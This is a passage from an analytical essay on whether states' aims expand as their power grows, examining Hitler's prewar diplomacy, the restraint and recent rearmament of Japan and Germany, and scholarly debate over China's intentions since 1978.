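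This also limits Fischer's case for continuity with Imperial Germany. Hillgruber accepts that Hitler's territorial aims resembled those of 1918, but he regards the plan to remake Europe on racial lines and exterminate its Jews as entirely different.

### Kershaw's synthesis

Kershaw tests the two views by asking who made each decision. Any nationalist German government would probably have rearmed and left the League of Nations, so Hitler decided little more than the timing of the withdrawal in October 1933. He played a larger part in the pact with Poland, which the foreign ministry had thought neither possible nor desirable. The naval agreement with Britain in June 1935 was largely his own idea. Neurath, the foreign minister, called it "dilettante" and took no part in the negotiations.

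The remilitarization of the Rhineland was partly planned and partly opportunistic. The army and foreign ministry were already discussing it, and negotiation might have achieved it. Hitler instead chose a sudden military move, partly to exploit the quarrel over Italy's invasion of Abyssinia and partly to revive domestic support for his government.

Kershaw finds no initiative by any German agency that went against Hitler's wishes, which counts against the view that he was a weak dictator pushed along by others. But the arms race and his followers' expectations narrowed his choices. Officers wanted a larger army, industrialists wanted plunder, and each group could say it was working towards what Hitler wanted. In Kershaw's view, these pressures mostly sped him along a course he had already chosen.

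Most historians now take a position of this kind. *Functionalists vs. Intentionalists*, a look back at the debate twenty years on, says that most serious historians of the regime are to some extent both, and that the old dispute attracts little interest. Historians who combine the two views can still disagree about how much a particular decision was due to Hitler or to pressure from below.

If Kershaw is right, Germany's growing power was not the source of Hitler's largest aim, because he already held it when his party had almost no votes and his country almost no army. The German government's aims widened when Hitler became chancellor in 1933, before most of the country's rise. Some conservative officers, however, began by wanting limited revisions and accepted larger risks as Hitler kept succeeding.

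### From Munich to Poland

The table separates what Hitler had in mind beforehand from what he decided as events unfolded.

| Step | Foreseen | Improvised |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, March 1938 | Taking control of Austria | The timing, and full annexation |
| Sudetenland, September 1938 | Destroying Czechoslovakia by war | A settlement that gave him the border areas without one |
| Prague, March 1939 | Eliminating the rest of the Czech state | The use of a Slovak crisis as the occasion |
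| Poland, September 1939 | Gaining land in the east | Poland as an enemy, the pact with Stalin, war with Britain and France |

Hitler seems to have decided to annex Austria outright only after his troops had crossed the border and ecstatic crowds had welcomed him in Linz, where he had grown up. In the preceding days, Göring had pushed harder than Hitler for action. But Hitler had talked several times in 1937 of settling the Austrian question by force, so only the form of the takeover was a surprise.

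In the summer of 1938 Hitler said he would smash Czechoslovakia by military action. Kershaw thinks Hitler meant it, and that only the concessions at the Munich conference on 29 September stopped him. Germany received the Sudetenland without fighting. Three weeks later Hitler ordered the army to prepare to eliminate what was left of the Czech state.

In March 1939 a dispute between the Czech government and the Slovaks gave Hitler his chance. German troops occupied Prague on 15 March, and Slovakia became a satellite. Taylor called this an unforeseen by-product of events in Slovakia, which is fair about the timing but ignores the order of the previous October. After the occupation, Hitler could no longer say that he only wanted to unite Germans, which had been his best public argument.

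Hitler handled Poland with much less foresight. In October 1938 Germany asked for the port of Danzig and for road and rail links across the "corridor" of Polish land that cut off East Prussia, and offered to extend their 1934 pact in exchange. Poland refused, and Britain guaranteed its independence on 31 March 1939. Within days he told the army to be ready to attack at any time from 1 September.

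Hitler's purpose had changed less than his target, which was now Poland. On 23 May 1939 he told his commanders that Danzig was "not the subject of the dispute at all" and that Germany needed living space in the east. He said that further gains would require bloodshed and that they should not expect "a repetition of the Czech affair".

On 23 August 1939 Germany signed a non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union, the country Hitler most wanted to conquer. Carl Burckhardt, the League of Nations commissioner in Danzig, later reported that Hitler had told him on 11 August that everything he did was "directed against Russia". According to Burckhardt, Hitler said that if the West gave him no choice, he would make terms with Moscow, defeat the West and then turn east. Some historians doubt this account because it matches the events of the next two years so closely.

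Hitler still hoped to keep Britain out of the war. On 25 August he offered to guarantee the British Empire once he had dealt with Poland. Later that day, Britain signed an alliance with Poland, Italy said it was not ready to fight, and he called off an attack set for the next morning. But he was no longer looking for a settlement. On 29 August the army's chief of staff, Franz Halder, noted the plan in his diary. Polish negotiators would come to Berlin on the 30th, the talks would collapse on the 31st, and Germany would use force on 1 September. Britain and France declared war two days after the invasion.

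Easy successes had sped up Hitler's expansion. In 1937 he had set a deadline of 1943–45 for acting, yet less than two years later he had taken both of his first targets and was attacking a third country. Munich left him with a low opinion of British and French leaders, whom he called "little worms" when speaking to his commanders. It also weakened his critics at home. Some officers had planned a coup in September 1938 in case he started a war over the Sudetenland. In August 1939 one of their circle, General Eduard Wagner, wrote to his wife that he was delighted at the prospect of making quick work of the Poles.

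Hitler had reasons for haste besides his earlier successes. Other countries were rearming, arms production was straining the German economy, and he increasingly felt that time was against him. His successes and these pressures both encouraged haste in 1939, so we can't say how much each contributed. The choice of target also partly explains Wagner's enthusiasm, since nearly all Germans resented the Polish border.

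### What an observer could have inferred in 1935

In the summer of 1935, Germany did not appear to be preparing to conquer Russia. It had left the League of Nations and brought back conscription, as other nationalist governments might have done. Its non-aggression pact with Poland and its agreement to limit its fleet to 35 percent of the size of Britain's looked like restraint. Austrian Nazis had killed their country's chancellor in an attempted coup in July 1934, but Hitler disowned them when it failed.

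This conduct revealed little about Germany's aims, as is usual when a state is still weak, but *Mein Kampf* could reveal much more. Suppose an observer initially thinks that 10 percent of governments like Hitler's aim at vast conquests. If 90 percent of leaders bent on conquest would have written such a book, but only 5 percent of other leaders would have, reading it should raise the observer's estimate that Hitler's government had vast aims from 10 percent to 67 percent.

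The weak point in this reasoning is the 5 percent figure. Many politicians write rash things in opposition and drop them in office, and an observer who put the figure at 40 percent would have reached only 20 percent. Hitler's speeches encouraged people to think he had mellowed, and English readers had only an abridged translation of *Mein Kampf* until 1939. Trevor-Roper reports that the British historian Robert Ensor nevertheless read the book, insisted that Hitler meant it, and correctly forecast his course.

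The Second Book and Liebmann's notes would have made the case much stronger, but neither was available to outsiders. A careful reader of *Mein Kampf* in 1935 could have expected Germany to try to win over Britain and eventually to fight for land in Russia, but nothing in the book gave reason to expect a pact with Stalin or a war with Britain that began over Poland.

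## West Germany and Japan after 1945

Japan and West Germany grew faster after the Second World War than most other large countries, but neither fought for territory or built nuclear weapons. They are the best-known examples of states that became much richer without demanding much. But the United States defended both countries and kept troops there, so scholars disagree about how much their restraint reveals about their leaders' aims.

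### Fast growth and narrow aims

The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Japan's economy grew by about 9 percent a year between 1950 and 1973, and Germany's by nearly 6 percent. His German figures include East Germany. The table shows defence spending alongside this growth.

| | Japan | West Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Economy relative to the American one, 1950 | 11% | 18% |
| The same, 1973 | 35% | 27% |
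| The same, 1990 | 40% | 22% |
| Rank in the world economy at market exchange rates, 1990 | Second | Third |
| Defence spending as a share of national income, mid-1950s | 1.8% | About 4% |
| The same, mid-1970s | 0.8% | About 3.5% |
| The same, 1990 | 1.0% | Just under 3% |

In 1976 the Japanese cabinet capped defence spending at 1 percent of gross national product. It dropped the formal cap in 1987, but spending stayed close to 1 percent for more than thirty years. One percent of such a large economy still paid for substantial forces, and by 2000 Japan had the second or third largest defence budget in the world. But the share of national income that Japan spent on defence had fallen since the 1950s, even as the country grew rich.

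West Germany was less reluctant to arm than Japan, and it had nearly half a million soldiers in the 1980s. But it put its combat forces under the command of NATO, the American-led alliance, and had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory.

West Germany's territorial claims shrank as it became more powerful. Poland and the Soviet Union had taken about a quarter of the land Germany held in 1937, and early West German governments refused to accept the loss. In a 1970 treaty, West Germany accepted the Polish border along the Oder and Neisse rivers in practice but left the final decision to a future peace settlement. In November 1990, six weeks after unification, Germany signed a treaty that confirmed the border permanently.

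Germany thus gave up the claim just as it became larger, though it had little choice. The wartime Allies made acceptance of the border a condition of unification, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl hesitated for months, partly because he feared losing the votes of Germans expelled from the east. Germany's later conduct is better evidence, because no German government revived the claim after the last Russian troops left in 1994, even though Poland was far weaker than Germany.

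West Germany did have one large territorial aim, which was to unite with East Germany. The government had announced this aim openly since 1949, when it was written into the constitution. West Germany acted when the end of Soviet opposition made unity feasible, and achieved it by negotiation.

Japan still claims islands held by Russia and South Korea, but it has not used force to recover them. In 1967 its prime minister, Satō Eisaku, announced three non-nuclear principles, under which Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country.

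### Waltz's forecast

In a 1993 article, translated into Turkish as *Uluslararası Politikanın Değişen Yapısı*, Kenneth Waltz predicted that this restraint would not last. He argued that a great power's economy widens its interests and draws it deeper into world affairs, and that a great power without nuclear weapons remains exposed to states that have them. He thought this applied to Germany as well as Japan. German exports had exceeded American ones in four of the seven years from 1986 to 1992, and one of Kohl's advisers had said that Germany wanted to lead in eastern Europe.

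Waltz believed that Japan's leaders already wanted a larger military role and that the public was holding them back. He compared this to Zakaria's account of the United States a century earlier, when Congress restrained ambitious presidents.

Waltz repeated the forecast for Japan in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000). He called the choice not to become a great power "a structural anomaly" and said states usually correct it "sooner" rather than later. He expected Japan's nuclear inhibitions to expire as memories of the war faded. His best evidence was a secret 1969 Foreign Ministry report, which recommended doing without nuclear weapons "for the time being" while keeping the technical and economic means to build them. Other realists made similar arguments, and The National Interest's *Less is More* held that anarchy compels states to become great powers if they have the capabilities.

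More than thirty years later, neither country has nuclear weapons. Waltz was more accurate in predicting that they would seek greater international standing, since both campaigned for permanent seats on the United Nations Security Council, including jointly with India and Brazil in 2005. But a permanent seat is a much smaller aim than an independent nuclear force.

Waltz qualified his forecast so heavily that it is hard to say what would prove it wrong. He wrote that realist theory is better at predicting what will happen than when, that a dominant power can suppress attempts to balance against it, and that governments may ignore the pressures on them if they accept the consequences. He also thought Japan's ability to build a nuclear bomb quickly already protected it without alarming its neighbours too much.

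Japan's economic power has also declined relative to that of other countries. At market exchange rates, its economy was more than 70 percent as large as the American one in 1995 and is now less than a sixth as large, partly because the yen has fallen. China's economy overtook Japan's in 2010, and Germany's did in 2023. If growing wealth were going to make Japan want nuclear weapons, it should have done so by the 1990s.

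### Protection, law, belief or lack of choice

The simplest explanation is that American protection made wider military aims unnecessary. Waltz reports that Yoshida Shigeru, prime minister in the early 1950s, suggested relying on the United States until Japan had rebuilt its economy and could gradually become self-reliant. As late as 2000, the United States kept about 100,000 troops each in East Asia and western Europe. On this account, Japan and West Germany wanted security as much as other states did but let the United States provide much of it. Japanese officials worried when that protection looked less certain, as when President Carter moved to withdraw troops from South Korea in the 1970s.

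A second explanation, that the victors wrote restraint into law, fits Japan better than West Germany. American officials drafted Japan's 1947 constitution, whose Article 9 renounces war and the maintenance of armed forces. Germans wrote West Germany's 1949 Basic Law under Allied supervision, and it bans preparing for a war of aggression but allows an army.

Japanese governments have worked around Article 9 without amending it. Since the mid-1950s they have held that the Self-Defense Forces are constitutional, and in 2014 the cabinet decided that the forces could sometimes fight to defend an ally. Waltz thought Japan could declare purely defensive nuclear weapons constitutional too. An amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of parliament and a majority in a referendum, so Article 9 has survived partly because politicians have doubted the public would vote to change it. To that extent, the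 legal explanation depends on what Japanese people believe.

The political scientist Thomas Berger makes those beliefs his main explanation. In *Norms, Identity, and National Security in Germany and Japan* (1996), he points out that both countries kept playing down military force even as their relative power grew and their surroundings changed dramatically. Analysts had predicted since the 1950s that the two countries would take on larger military roles. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of his book *Cultures of Antimilitarism*, opposition to military power became so deeply rooted that even joining international peacekeeping forces met widespread resistance at home. Peter Katzenstein, who edited the volume containing Berger's essay, also explains Japanese security policy through social and legal norms.

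Berger's evidence is strong evidence against the idea that growing power is enough to widen a state's aims. It shows less clearly whether the two countries were restrained by their beliefs or by American protection, because the United States was still defending both when he wrote. A government that disliked military force would have behaved much like one that was happy to let an ally pay for its defense.

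Some critics argue that neither country was ever free to choose. The Allies occupied West Germany until 1955 and kept some rights over it until 1990, while the United States governed Okinawa until 1972. Waltz says that the United States suppressed balancing in Europe and that its troops and guarantees in Asia were meant to prevent a new balance of power there. If so, the two countries' restraint is weak evidence of what an independent rising state would want.

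But both governments refused American requests to do more. In 1953 American negotiators wanted Japan to raise an army of more than 300,000, and Yoshida's government offered 180,000. In the Gulf War of 1991, Japan paid $13 billion and neither country sent combat troops. The treaty that settled German unification allowed Germany up to 370,000 soldiers, yet by the early 2020s it had only about 180,000. American control can't explain why both countries did so much less militarily than Washington would have accepted. It may explain why they did not seek nuclear weapons or leave the alliance, since Washington would have opposed both.

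The explanations lead to different expectations if American protection weakens.

| Explanation | What should follow if protection weakens |
|---|---|
| American protection | Fast rearmament, and eventually nuclear weapons |
| Imposed constitutions | Little change until governments amend or reinterpret the rules |
| Changed beliefs | Reluctant rearmament, kept within alliances and disputed at home |
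| No freedom to choose | Independent policies and wider demands that American control had prevented |

### Rearmament since 2022

Three days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a special fund of €100 billion for the German armed forces. The threat from Russia explains this step better than a loss of American protection does, because the United States was sending more troops to Europe at the time. Doubts about the United States mattered more in March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office. The German parliament then amended the constitution to exempt defence spending above 1 percent of national income from its limits on borrowing.

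German defence spending has risen very sharply since then. The defence ministry asked for €109.7 billion in its core budget for 2027, a third more than in 2026, plus about €30 billion from the fund created in 2022 (Höller, 2026, *German defense minister sees smooth sailing in parliament*). The planned total is €139.4 billion, the highest since the end of the Cold War and roughly 3 percent of national income (Hausding, 2026, *Deutlicher Anstieg bei den Verteidigungsausgaben*, published by the German parliament). Parliament passed the federal budget on 27 November (Euronews, 2026, *German Bundestag approves record 2027 budget as borrowing hits €210bn*).

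According to Höller, opposition parties on both the left and the right called the spending plan reckless or insufficiently transparent. This objection is milder than the hostility to armed force that Berger described, which suggests that German beliefs can change within a few years when a threat is close enough. Berger's argument fits better with how Germany uses its forces. Germany is stationing a brigade in Lithuania as part of NATO's defence of the Baltic states, and it is buying American F-35 aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs. Friedrich Merz, now chancellor, said in 2025 that he wanted to discuss nuclear protection with France and Britain, which would add another protector but leave Germany without its own nuclear weapons.

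Japan changed course in December 2022, when it decided to acquire missiles that could strike bases in an enemy's territory and to raise security spending to 2 percent of national income by fiscal 2027. Its leaders cited China's military growth, North Korea's missiles and the war in Ukraine. Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP calls for defense spending hike* (2026) reports that the government of Takaichi Sanae met the target in fiscal 2025, two years early.

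The 2 percent includes items such as the coast guard and improvements to airports. The draft budget for fiscal 2026 has about 10.6 trillion yen of security-related spending, of which 8.8 trillion is for defence itself, according to an Arabic-language report on elbalad.news (2026) that cites the Japan Times.

By late 2026 the government was arguing over how much to spend on defence in the five years from fiscal 2027. Jiji Press's *Japan Ruling Bloc Discusses Funding Sources for Defense Spending* (2026) reports that the Defence Ministry wanted 70 to 80 trillion yen and the Finance Ministry about 50 trillion, compared with 43 trillion under the existing plan. Takaichi was reluctant to raise taxes for defence because she wanted to cut the tax on food. AsiaOne's *Japan eyeing $451b five-year defence plan, below military's wishes, Asahi reports* (2026) put the new plan at 56.3 trillion yen. A few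 days later The Straits Times' *Pentagon official indicates US hope for greater defence spending by Japan* (2026) put it at just under 60 trillion, which would probably fall short of the 3.5 percent of national income that Washington wants its allies to spend.

This dispute is some evidence against the view that American control was what held Japan back, because the United States is now pressing Japan to arm faster and the Japanese government still chooses to spend less than Washington and its own defence ministry want. American pressure also makes rearmament weaker evidence of independent ambition, since Germany and Japan are partly doing what the United States has asked.

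Japan's nuclear debate has moved in a direction that Waltz did not predict. Blueconomy's *Giappone, il governo accelera sulla revisione dei principi non nucleari* (2026) reports that the government is considering an exception to the third non-nuclear principle, so that American ships carrying nuclear weapons could call at Japanese ports in an emergency. Takaichi has called the ban on bringing nuclear weapons into Japan unrealistic because the country depends on American nuclear protection. An exception would tie Japan more closely to the United States. Japan might still build its own weapons if American protection failed altogether. That protection has not failed, so this part of the protection explanation remains untested.

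Chinese officials see much wider aims behind the build-up. *Japan pushes for substantial increase in defense spending* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the foreign ministry describing the build-up as faster "remilitarization". It also quotes a military expert who sees a shift towards offensive capabilities. Long-range missiles could serve either a defensive Japan or an expansionist one, so buying them does not show which aims Japan has. Neither Japan nor Germany has made a new territorial demand since 2022.

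But Japan has widened the area it might fight to protect. In November 2025 Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which under Japanese law could allow its forces to fight alongside the United States. This resembles Yamagata's line of interest, but Yamagata was writing as Japan rose. By the time Takaichi spoke, Japan had declined relative to both China and the United States for three decades, so defenders of the weak claim cannot treat its rearmament as the delayed result of its rise. The rearmament fits defensive realism better, because Japan's leaders began to arm more heavily as a neighbour grew stronger.

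## China since 1978

In December 1978 the Chinese Communist Party, with Deng Xiaoping emerging as its leader, turned from Mao Zedong's class struggle to economic growth. The shift fits Legro's argument in *What China Will Want* that governing ideas change after they visibly fail. National output rose from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to about $17 trillion in 2023, and China now has the world's second-largest economy.

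China is the only one of the seven cases still in progress, and the Communist Party keeps most of its records from these years closed. Historians can read what Bismarck and Hitler said in private, but scholars of China have to rely on official statements, a few internal speeches and the government's conduct. They disagree sharply about what these show about China's aims.

### Hiding and biding

After the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, Deng set out the doctrine for which he is best known abroad. By then, Western governments had imposed sanctions, and communist governments in eastern Europe were beginning to fall. Officials later combined his advice into a longer list of maxims, and his successors changed the wording several times.

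| Date | Speaker | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| September 1989 | Deng, to party leaders | Observe coolly, hold our ground, act calmly |
| April 1992 | Deng, in conversation | *Tao guang yang hui*, usually translated as "hide capabilities and bide time" |
| November 2003 | Zheng Bijian, a party theorist, at the Boao Forum | *Heping jueqi*, "peaceful rise" |
| April 2004 | President Hu Jintao, at the same forum | *Heping fazhan*, "peaceful development" |
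| July 2009 | Hu, to China's ambassadors | "Uphold" hiding and biding, and "actively" get some things done |
| October 2013 | President Xi Jinping, at a conference on neighbouring countries | *Fenfa youwei*, "strive for achievement" |

The dispute over Deng's maxim is partly about translation. The four characters literally mean something like "conceal brightness, nourish obscurity", and they don't refer to capabilities or to a time when the hiding will end. Chinese diplomats have argued that the phrase simply recommends modesty, which a country can practise at any level of power. More suspicious readers connect it with Goujian, an ancient king who served the ruler who had defeated him, secretly rebuilt his own state and then destroyed that ruler.

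Deng's recorded remarks fall between these readings. In April 1992 he said that China would become a considerable political force only if it worked quietly for some years, and that its words would then carry a different weight. He clearly expected the low profile to bring China influence, but he didn't say how China would use it. In December 1990 he had said that China should not lead the developing countries because it could not afford to, was not strong enough, and would gain nothing from the role. Growth would remove the first two reasons but not the third.

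Doshi (2021), in *The long game*, makes the strongest case that the restraint was conditional. He quotes a 1998 speech in which Deng's successor, Jiang Zemin, told ambassadors that the contrast between China's position and international conditions made hiding and biding necessary. If the restraint was conditional, we would expect Chinese leaders to change the policy when they thought the balance of power had changed. Hu amended the wording in 2009, a year after the financial crisis began in the United States.

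Restraint can be conditional without being deceptive. China never hid its main territorial claims. When Deng visited Tokyo in 1978, he proposed shelving the dispute over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China calls the Diaoyu, and leaving it to a wiser generation. Those claims look like aims that China announced but postponed because it was too weak to pursue them. Concealment is more plausible in the case of any wish to displace the United States, which the government has always denied.

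Chinese leaders used "peaceful rise" as an official slogan for only a few months. According to the Heritage Foundation's *China's 'peaceful' rise at stake in power struggle* (2004), Hu adopted the phrase in a speech for the 110th anniversary of Mao's birth in December 2003 and used it again at a Politburo study session in February. Some critics in China thought "rise" would frighten the neighbours, while others feared that "peaceful" would make threats against Taiwan less credible. Both objections were about how the slogan would sound, so its replacement is weak evidence of whether China's aims had changed.

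Xi's 2013 wording went further than Hu's because it dropped the instruction to keep a low profile. According to *A Revanchist Chinese Foreign Policy with Xi Jinping’s Politics in Command* (2025), the three leaders before Xi used foreign policy to serve development at home, while Xi has used the wealth and power they built up. Xi took over at around the time China reached a new level of power, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two changes. But Hu had begun to loosen the doctrine three years earlier, so Xi's personality cannot explain all of the change.

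### A long plan or a response to threats

Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, argues that China has followed three successive strategies to displace the United States. From 1989 it tried to weaken American influence in Asia, for example by buying submarines, mines and missiles that could keep American ships away from its coast. After 2008 it began to build its own regional order, with aircraft carriers, infrastructure loans and a new development bank. Since about 2016, when Britain voted to leave the European Union and Americans elected Donald Trump, it has tried to extend that effort to the rest of the world.

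His main evidence is a large collection of party documents, leaders' speeches and memoirs, which he compares with what China bought and which organizations it joined. The turning points all follow events that changed how Chinese leaders saw American power or the American threat. Other scholars had already noticed that China was active during the quiet years. *China's Grand Strategy and U.S. Primacy* (Wang, 2006) argued that China was balancing American power in a "smart" way that avoided an open challenge.

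Doshi's *The Long Game* gives less clear evidence of concealed aims than its title suggests. In his chronology, China began working against American influence when the Tiananmen sanctions, the American victory in the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse made the United States look dangerous. It expanded the effort as it grew stronger. A government that had planned all along to displace the United States could have acted this way, but so could one that began out of fear and acquired larger aims as it succeeded.

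Scobell and He (2026) think Beijing is driven by an instinctive fear that the United States wants to break up China and end Communist rule. They call its strategic intentions "remarkably parochial and inwardly focused". They still regard China as a serious challenge to American interests, since a frightened government can be dangerous without wanting to run the world.

An older forecast is easier to check because it included dates. In *Interpreting China's Grand Strategy* (2000), published by RAND, Michael Swaine and Ashley Tellis described China's policy since the 1980s as "calculative". China concentrated on growth, kept good relations with the major powers, avoided using force where it could and postponed its territorial claims without dropping them. They expected this to continue until at least 2015–2020. They thought a more assertive policy was likely after that if China kept growing,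 because earlier rising powers had usually become more assertive.

China did become more assertive, a few years earlier than Swaine and Tellis expected. This is a better result for the weak claim than Waltz's prediction about Japan, which had no deadline. But they also thought an assertive China might look for new allies and client states, and China's only formal defence treaty is still the one it signed with North Korea in 1961.

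### "Unambiguous, enduring, and limited"

*What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan 2025), published in International Security, is the most direct recent challenge to the view that aims grow with power. It responds to writers such as Friedberg, who argues in *Hegemony with Chinese Characteristics* (2011) that rising states tend to challenge arrangements made while they were weak, a view Gilpin shares. Kang and his colleagues conclude that China's aims are "unambiguous, enduring, and limited", and that this contradicts the expectation that a state's interests grow with its power.

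They drew on 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi. Their main sources were the party newspaper People's Daily, the party magazine Qiushi, and speeches by Xi and other senior officials. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, which reprints the opening of the article, lists the three phrases they analysed with the help of computer-assisted text analysis:

- "struggle", which some foreign analysts read as a call to confront other countries;
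- "rise of the East, decline of the West";
- "no intention to replace the United States".

Kang, Wong and Chan found that "struggle" overwhelmingly referred to domestic problems such as corruption and poverty, according to a reader's review posted on Sinica, a podcast about China. *What China Doesn't Want* (2025), a shorter version they wrote for Foreign Affairs, reports that the phrase about East and West appeared in only 32 People's Daily articles, and that cooperation was the dominant theme of the 176 speeches between 2012 and 2024 in which Xi referred to the United States. They also read 290 speeches by Xi and his foreign ministers and found no stated wish for China to become a hegemon that sets global rules alone.

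In summer 2026 International Security printed four letters in response, along with a reply by Kang, Wong and Chan, as *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026). Minran Liu's *We want to know what China wants* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026) summarizes Doshi's letter as complaining that Kang, Wong and Chan selected evidence in a way that makes it easy to treat an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Liu thinks this criticism is important, but argues that people who are sure China wants to dominate Asia should also say what evidence would change their minds.

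Gruffydd-Jones (2026) objects that the data show only "what China says it wants". Kang and his colleagues had anticipated this objection and answered that China teaches the same messages in primary schools, so they are at least what the government wants its own people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones replies that this may still differ from what the government believes. Pekingnology defends the original argument, saying that decades of such teaching make it politically harder for the government to contradict the messages openly. That may be right, but years of peace propaganda did not stop Hitler from going to war.

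In another letter, the political scientists Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall criticize the counting itself. As Doshi and colleagues' exchange shows, a search for "the United States" misses the euphemisms Chinese officials usually choose when they attack it. Frequency can also be a poor guide to importance. Xi rarely names the United States in such attacks, so foreign governments took great notice in March 2023 when he publicly accused Western countries led by the United States of containing and suppressing China. The fourth letter is by Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou of the Swedish Defence University.

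These objections undermine the finding about global ambitions much more than the one about territory, because China openly stated most of its territorial claims while it was weak.

### Has China claimed more as it rose?

Kang and his colleagues point out that the Qing dynasty, which ruled until 1912, controlled 13 million square kilometres at its height. China today has about 9.4 million and does not claim most of the rest, which is now in Mongolia, Russia and Central Asia. The dashed line that marks China's claims in the South China Sea first appeared on an official map in 1948, under the Nationalist government. It had eleven dashes, and the Communists later removed two near Vietnam.

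M. Taylor Fravel's *Strong Borders, Secure Nation* (2008) provides a fuller record, covering 23 territorial disputes since 1949. It finds that China offered compromises in 17 of them and often accepted less than half of the contested land. In its settlement with Tajikistan, a far weaker neighbour, China received about 1,000 of the roughly 28,000 square kilometres it had claimed. Such restraint should count heavily as evidence of limited aims.

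But Fravel's explanation makes China's record in territorial disputes less reassuring than the totals suggest. He found that China tended to compromise when it faced unrest at home, as after the Tibetan revolt of 1959 and the protests of 1989, because it needed its neighbours' help to control its border regions. It never offered to compromise over Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan. It used force in six disputes, usually when it thought its position was getting worse. If China feels secure at home, it might have less reason to make concessions, and the disputes that remain are the ones it found hardest to settle.

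Denny Roy, writing in Asia Times, says that China's claims have grown, though modestly and mostly in Bhutan. He thinks the recent additions are small because the old claims were already vast. China began its rise as a fallen empire with a long list of lost lands, so it could expand for decades without adding to the list. If he is right, the lack of new claims is weaker evidence than it seems that China's aims haven't grown. But his argument doesn't explain why China settled so many of its old claims for little in return.

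The claim to Taiwan is also less continuous than Kang and his colleagues suggest. They quote a Qing negotiator refusing to cede the island in 1895 and Mao insisting in 1958 that it was Chinese. But in 1936 Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that his party would support the independence struggles of Taiwan and Korea, both then Japanese colonies. Historians disagree about how much weight the remark deserves. The Nationalists and then the Communists were committed to recovering the island by the 1940s, so the economic growth that followed 1978 did not create this aim.

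### Fixed goals and greater risks

China may become more dangerous as it grows stronger, even if its goals have not changed since 1949. Ghiselli (2026) and Hall make this point in their letter, writing that Beijing's "operational tempo and risk tolerance have risen as its capabilities have grown". From the other side of the debate, Pekingnology asks whether greater capabilities have enlarged the set of issues over which China will use coercion or only "thickened enforcement" on the existing issues.

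A simple calculation shows how a government can accept more risk without valuing its goal more. Suppose it gains *B* from an operation that enforces a claim, such as blocking a foreign supply ship, and would lose *L* if the operation led to a war. It will go ahead if the probability of war is below

*p* = *B* / *L*.

If *B* is 10 and *L* is 300, the government will accept a risk of up to 3.3 percent. If a stronger navy reduces the expected loss to 100, it will accept up to 10 percent, even though its goal and its dislike of war have not changed.

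More frequent operations add to the danger even if each one is no riskier. If each operation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious clash, a government that mounts 100 a year has about a 10 percent chance of at least one clash that year. With 1,000 a year, the chance is 63 percent.

China's conduct in the South China Sea fits this description closely. Between 2013 and 2015 it built about 3,200 acres of artificial land on seven reefs in the Spratly Islands, which it had claimed for decades, and then added runways and missiles. Its coast guard now regularly blocks Philippine ships. In March 2024 a blast from a Chinese water cannon injured crew members on a Philippine supply vessel, and in August 2025 a Chinese destroyer and a Chinese coast guard ship collided while chasing a Philippine patrol boat. Kang and his colleagues reply that every country in the region is building on disputed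 islets. Vietnam has done so on a large scale since 2021, but it has used its new islands to drive others away far less than China has.

Two visits to Taiwan by American politicians allow a rough comparison of China's reactions to similar provocations. When Newt Gingrich visited as speaker of the US House of Representatives in 1997, China protested but did little else. When Nancy Pelosi, also as speaker, visited in 2022, China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan and held several days of exercises. China's greater power isn't the only difference between the two cases, since relations were worse in 2022 and China distrusted Taiwan's ruling party. But China was much better armed by then than in 1996, when it backed down from a round of missile tests after the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups.

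China's military pressure on Taiwan has also become routine. Taiwan's defence ministry counted about 380 Chinese military flights into its air defence identification zone in 2020, more than 3,000 in 2024 and more than 3,700 in 2025. The zone extends beyond the island's airspace, and Taiwan asks aircraft to identify themselves there. In December 2025, China held large exercises around the island after Washington approved a major arms sale to Taiwan.

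Chan (2026), in *The Defensive Aggressor*, accepts much of this description but explains it differently. She argues that China's goals have stayed largely the same since 1949, while its tactics have changed in response to American pressure. Chinese flights near Taiwan, for example, often increase after events that Beijing thinks undermine its claim to the island. She adds that "the tools Beijing can deploy to pursue those goals are expanding", so even limited ambitions will affect other countries. Her explanation is compatible with Ghiselli and Hall's, since American policy can affect when China applies pressure while China's capabilities affect how much it applies.

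China has let opportunities pass, which is some evidence for Chan's view. Taiwanese security officials feared that Beijing would use the Iran war to press for unification, but early assessments found more persuasion campaigns and no military escalation in the Taiwan Strait. China was probably still deterred, so its restraint doesn't show that it has become content to wait.

Some statements by China's leaders suggest that they have become less patient about Taiwan. Mao told Henry Kissinger in 1973 that China could do without Taiwan for a hundred years. Xi said in 2013 that the two sides could not keep passing the problem from generation to generation. In Yoder's terms, the content of the goal is the same but its intensity may have risen. The calculation above assumed that *B* stayed at 10, but if Xi values unification more than Mao did, *B* has grown as well, and China would accept greater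 risks even without a stronger navy.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of China choosing for decades not to build what it could afford. It tested its first bomb in 1964, then kept a small arsenal for half a century and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. The Pentagon estimated China's stockpile at a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 in 2024. In December 2025 it still expected China to have more than 1,000 by 2030, although production had slowed. The United States has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile.

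China still says it would not use nuclear weapons first, though its nuclear force has tripled. It may fear that American missile defences and precise conventional weapons could leave a small force unable to retaliate. A larger force could also make the United States less willing to fight for Taiwan. This would reduce *L* and so make China willing to take greater risks there, even if it built the weapons only to protect itself.

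### Aims beyond territory

In *Is China a Status Quo Power?* (2003), Alastair Iain Johnston examined China's record in international institutions and its response to American power, and found it hard to call China clearly revisionist. China had joined most major organizations and complied with many of their rules. In 2013, when commentators were describing a sudden new assertiveness, he found that most of the conduct they cited from 2010 had precedents. The main exception was China's conduct in the South China Sea.

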